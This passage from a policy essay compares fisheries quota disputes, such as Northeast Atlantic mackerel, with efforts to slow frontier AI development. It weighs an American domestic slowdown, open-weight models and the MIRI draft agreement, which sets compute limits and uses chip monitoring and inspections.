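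The UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* lists shares of 30.55 percent for the UK, 26.40 for Norway, 12.00 for the Faroe Islands and 10.50 for Iceland. These total 79.45 percent and left about 61,000 tonnes for everyone else. Russia set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes, which exceeded the whole remainder even without counting the EU's share.

The EU did restrain itself at first, setting a provisional quota for the first half of 2026 in line with the scientific advice, according to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities* (2025). This did not persuade the others, and talks in March 2026 made no progress. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) puts the expected 2026 catch at about 400,000 tonnes, more than twice the advice.

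Governments have had more success acting together against Russia. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that the fisheries commission capped Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. Russian boats used to take about 90 percent of their mackerel there. Ships from other member countries may not refuel boats that carry more than the limit or take fish from them, and the EU, the UK and Iceland can keep such boats out of their ports. The EU turned some away in the summer of 2026. It is too early to know how much less Russia will catch, but outsiders are easier to restrain when they need the insiders' ports and fuel.

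In October 2026 ICES doubled its advised mackerel catch, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said the improvement vindicated the higher limit for 2026. One good year is weak evidence that the higher limit was right, because the Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, says the stock has shrunk by 72 percent since 2016. Gatt still wanted a sharing agreement among all the coastal states.

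Agreeing on a total limit is not enough. Countries that fish for yellowfin tuna in the Atlantic have a common limit, but boats have exceeded it for 12 years, and in November 2026 the governments again failed to agree on how to divide it, according to *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026).

### What a slowdown leaves for rivals

If a Scottish boat leaves mackerel in the sea, an Icelandic boat can catch it. AI research is different, because a Chinese company cannot copy an algorithm that no American company has discovered. The AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would therefore slow China too. Chinese developers who distill American models (train their own models on the outputs) would have weaker ones to work with, and spies would have less to steal.

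In August 2026 the group put the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter estimate, that an American pause might gain around six months. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could kill everyone. They seem to have used the size of the gap itself, without allowing for China having less American work to copy.

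The AI Futures Project's figures imply something about how much China depends on copying. If a six-month gap takes 12 months to close, Chinese developers working alone advance at half the American pace. Suppose that they now keep up only because they copy the rest, and that they would copy less if American companies discovered less. Let v be their own pace and s the reduced American pace, both as fractions of today's American pace. Then

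time until the lead is gone = gap ÷ (v × (1 − s))

total delay = (1 − s) × time until the lead is gone = gap ÷ v

| American pace | Time until a six-month lead is gone | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | 24 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 48 months | 12 months |

In this simple model, the United States can delay for a total of 12 months without losing its lead, however it spreads them out. If Chinese developers did not depend on copying at all, the limit would be six months. The model assumes steady speeds, so it would be a poor guide once AI greatly accelerated its own development. Still, it suggests why a domestic slowdown could last about a year, but not ten, without the United States losing its lead.

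### Should the United States slow down alone?

Amodei wants American companies to slow down but opposes a pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would therefore have the United States slow development at home, keep its export controls, and seek safety agreements with China. He has also welcomed a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other.

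Lifland thinks this plan relies too heavily on slowing down at home. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of delay, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind, while the government looked for ways to slow China.

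Opponents of a domestic slowdown argue that it would hand the lead to developers elsewhere. A government that stops development before negotiating also has less to offer in a deal. The EU's experience with mackerel partly supports them, since the EU followed the scientific advice on catch limits and four of its neighbors still agreed on a higher total without it.

The AI Futures Project answers that China might follow the American example because it also wants AI to be safe, and that the United States could speed up again if Chinese developers came too close. The United States would need to notice in time that its lead was shrinking. Misjudging the lead by three months would matter little if it were several years, but three months would be half of a six-month lead.

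Security is a better argument for pacing at home. The group thinks American companies are far from able to keep out spies backed by a foreign government. If a company races to build a very capable model and China steals it, the race has gained the United States almost nothing. Slowing down could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most, but only if companies use the time to improve their security.

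These positions are closer than they look. Amodei does not propose giving up the lead, and the AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing can gain at most a year or so. They mainly disagree about whether a year is enough to make AI safe. If it will take a decade, an agreement with China is necessary, whatever American companies do in the meantime.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models greatly increase the number of outsiders. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in hacking ability. These figures exclude the stronger models that developers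 keep to themselves, so open-weight models are probably further behind the true frontier.

Under Amodei's proposal, an American developer might have to wait 90 days before using a new model for research. If free models are only three months behind, anyone in the world could by then download one about as good. Under the nine-month wait the AI Futures Project suggested, foreign developers could use free models well ahead of those American researchers were allowed to use. A longer wait would still slow the American companies, but it would slow everyone else less.

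Open-weight developers that learn from closed models would also slow down if the closed models stopped improving. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so a government that wants to stop a dangerous ability from spreading has to act before the developer publishes the weights. The American government cannot order a Chinese company to withhold them.

### The MIRI draft agreement

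The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would try to bring in everyone. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and other countries would join over time. Its limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

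| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free to go ahead |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |

These limits are strict. Frontier developers train on thousands of AI chips, and a thousand Nvidia H100s could reach the upper limit in about a month.

Governments would enforce the limits by locating existing AI chips and tracking new ones from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, a hidden cluster of 16 could reach the lower threshold, where approval is required, in 18 days, but it would need about five years to reach the upper threshold, where the ban begins.

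Countries outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them still worked towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt the project by other means. These measures resemble the campaign against Russian mackerel boats, but chips may give the coalition more power than ports do, because few companies can make chips.

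The draft also bans research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to check. Scher and colleagues admit the ban is controversial, but think the limits would soon fail without it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today in a little over four years, or in about two and a half at the more recent estimate of a factor of six. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find out whether it was continuing.

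Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement. They also warn that the draft depends on AI continuing to need large numbers of chips. The draft lets countries keep their chips, so a government that broke the agreement might build a dangerous system before others could stop it. Destroying the chips would give more warning but also end much of AI's useful work.

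Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. Their most important concession is that limiting new training would not be enough if developers had already trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research. Inspectors would then also have to control how people used existing models. If Amodei is right about how much AI now helps to build its successors, the plan may already need these more intrusive controls, which Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

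### Checking another country's chips

A government can send auditors into its own companies, punish false reports and protect employees who speak up. It has none of these powers over a rival government, and the rival can also tamper with equipment in its own data centers. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors should be enough for a domestic slowdown, but expects that an agreement between states would need monitoring hardware, such as taps on the network connections between chips.

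The two governments would also worry about chips that neither had declared. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. To find undeclared chips, they would combine company records, data on electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. Inspectors would need regular physical access at first, because remote checking methods are still immature.

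In fisheries, such doubts can last for decades. ICES still gives little weight to mackerel catches from before 2000 because it suspects that boats left a lot of fish out of their reports. But it can check the reports against surveys of eggs and tagged fish. No similar survey can reveal how much secret AI research a country has done.

If the United States and China agreed to slow down before such methods were ready, the AI Futures Project thinks each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. With preparation, they could instead modify data centers so that the chips could run existing models but not train new ones. Preparing now would therefore make a later agreement less disruptive, even if neither government has decided to seek one.

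### One ceiling instead of shares

The MIRI draft sets the same ceiling for every training run and does not divide a total among countries or companies. This avoids the derby that a shared compute limit would cause, because one company's run does not use up anyone else's allowance. It also avoids the kind of quarrel the mackerel governments had over shares, because a country with ten data centers and a country with a thousand may train models of the same size.

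A common ceiling would favor those already ahead, though. American companies would keep the most capable models, and countries with more chips could serve more customers. China might see the agreement as a way to make its second place permanent, much as Iceland would have seen fishing shares based on 2005 catches.

Developers could also race beneath the ceiling. If the research ban were weak, they would compete to get the most out of 10²⁴ operations, as Canadian halibut boat owners competed to get the most out of a fixed number of licenses. And the reward for cheating would grow as the agreement succeeded, because a country that secretly went ahead would face rivals that had stopped.

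Idle chips add to that danger. The AI Futures Project calls them "dry tinder" because governments could start using them all for research on the day an agreement collapsed. Its *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a country that broke the deal would expect to lose its own chips.

Governments that wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it might still need to allocate shares of research compute. They could follow the halibut treaty and agree only on how much each country may use, leaving the United States and China to divide their shares among their own companies. Only the split between countries would then need negotiating, but the governments that share the mackerel fishery have been unable to agree on theirs since 2010.
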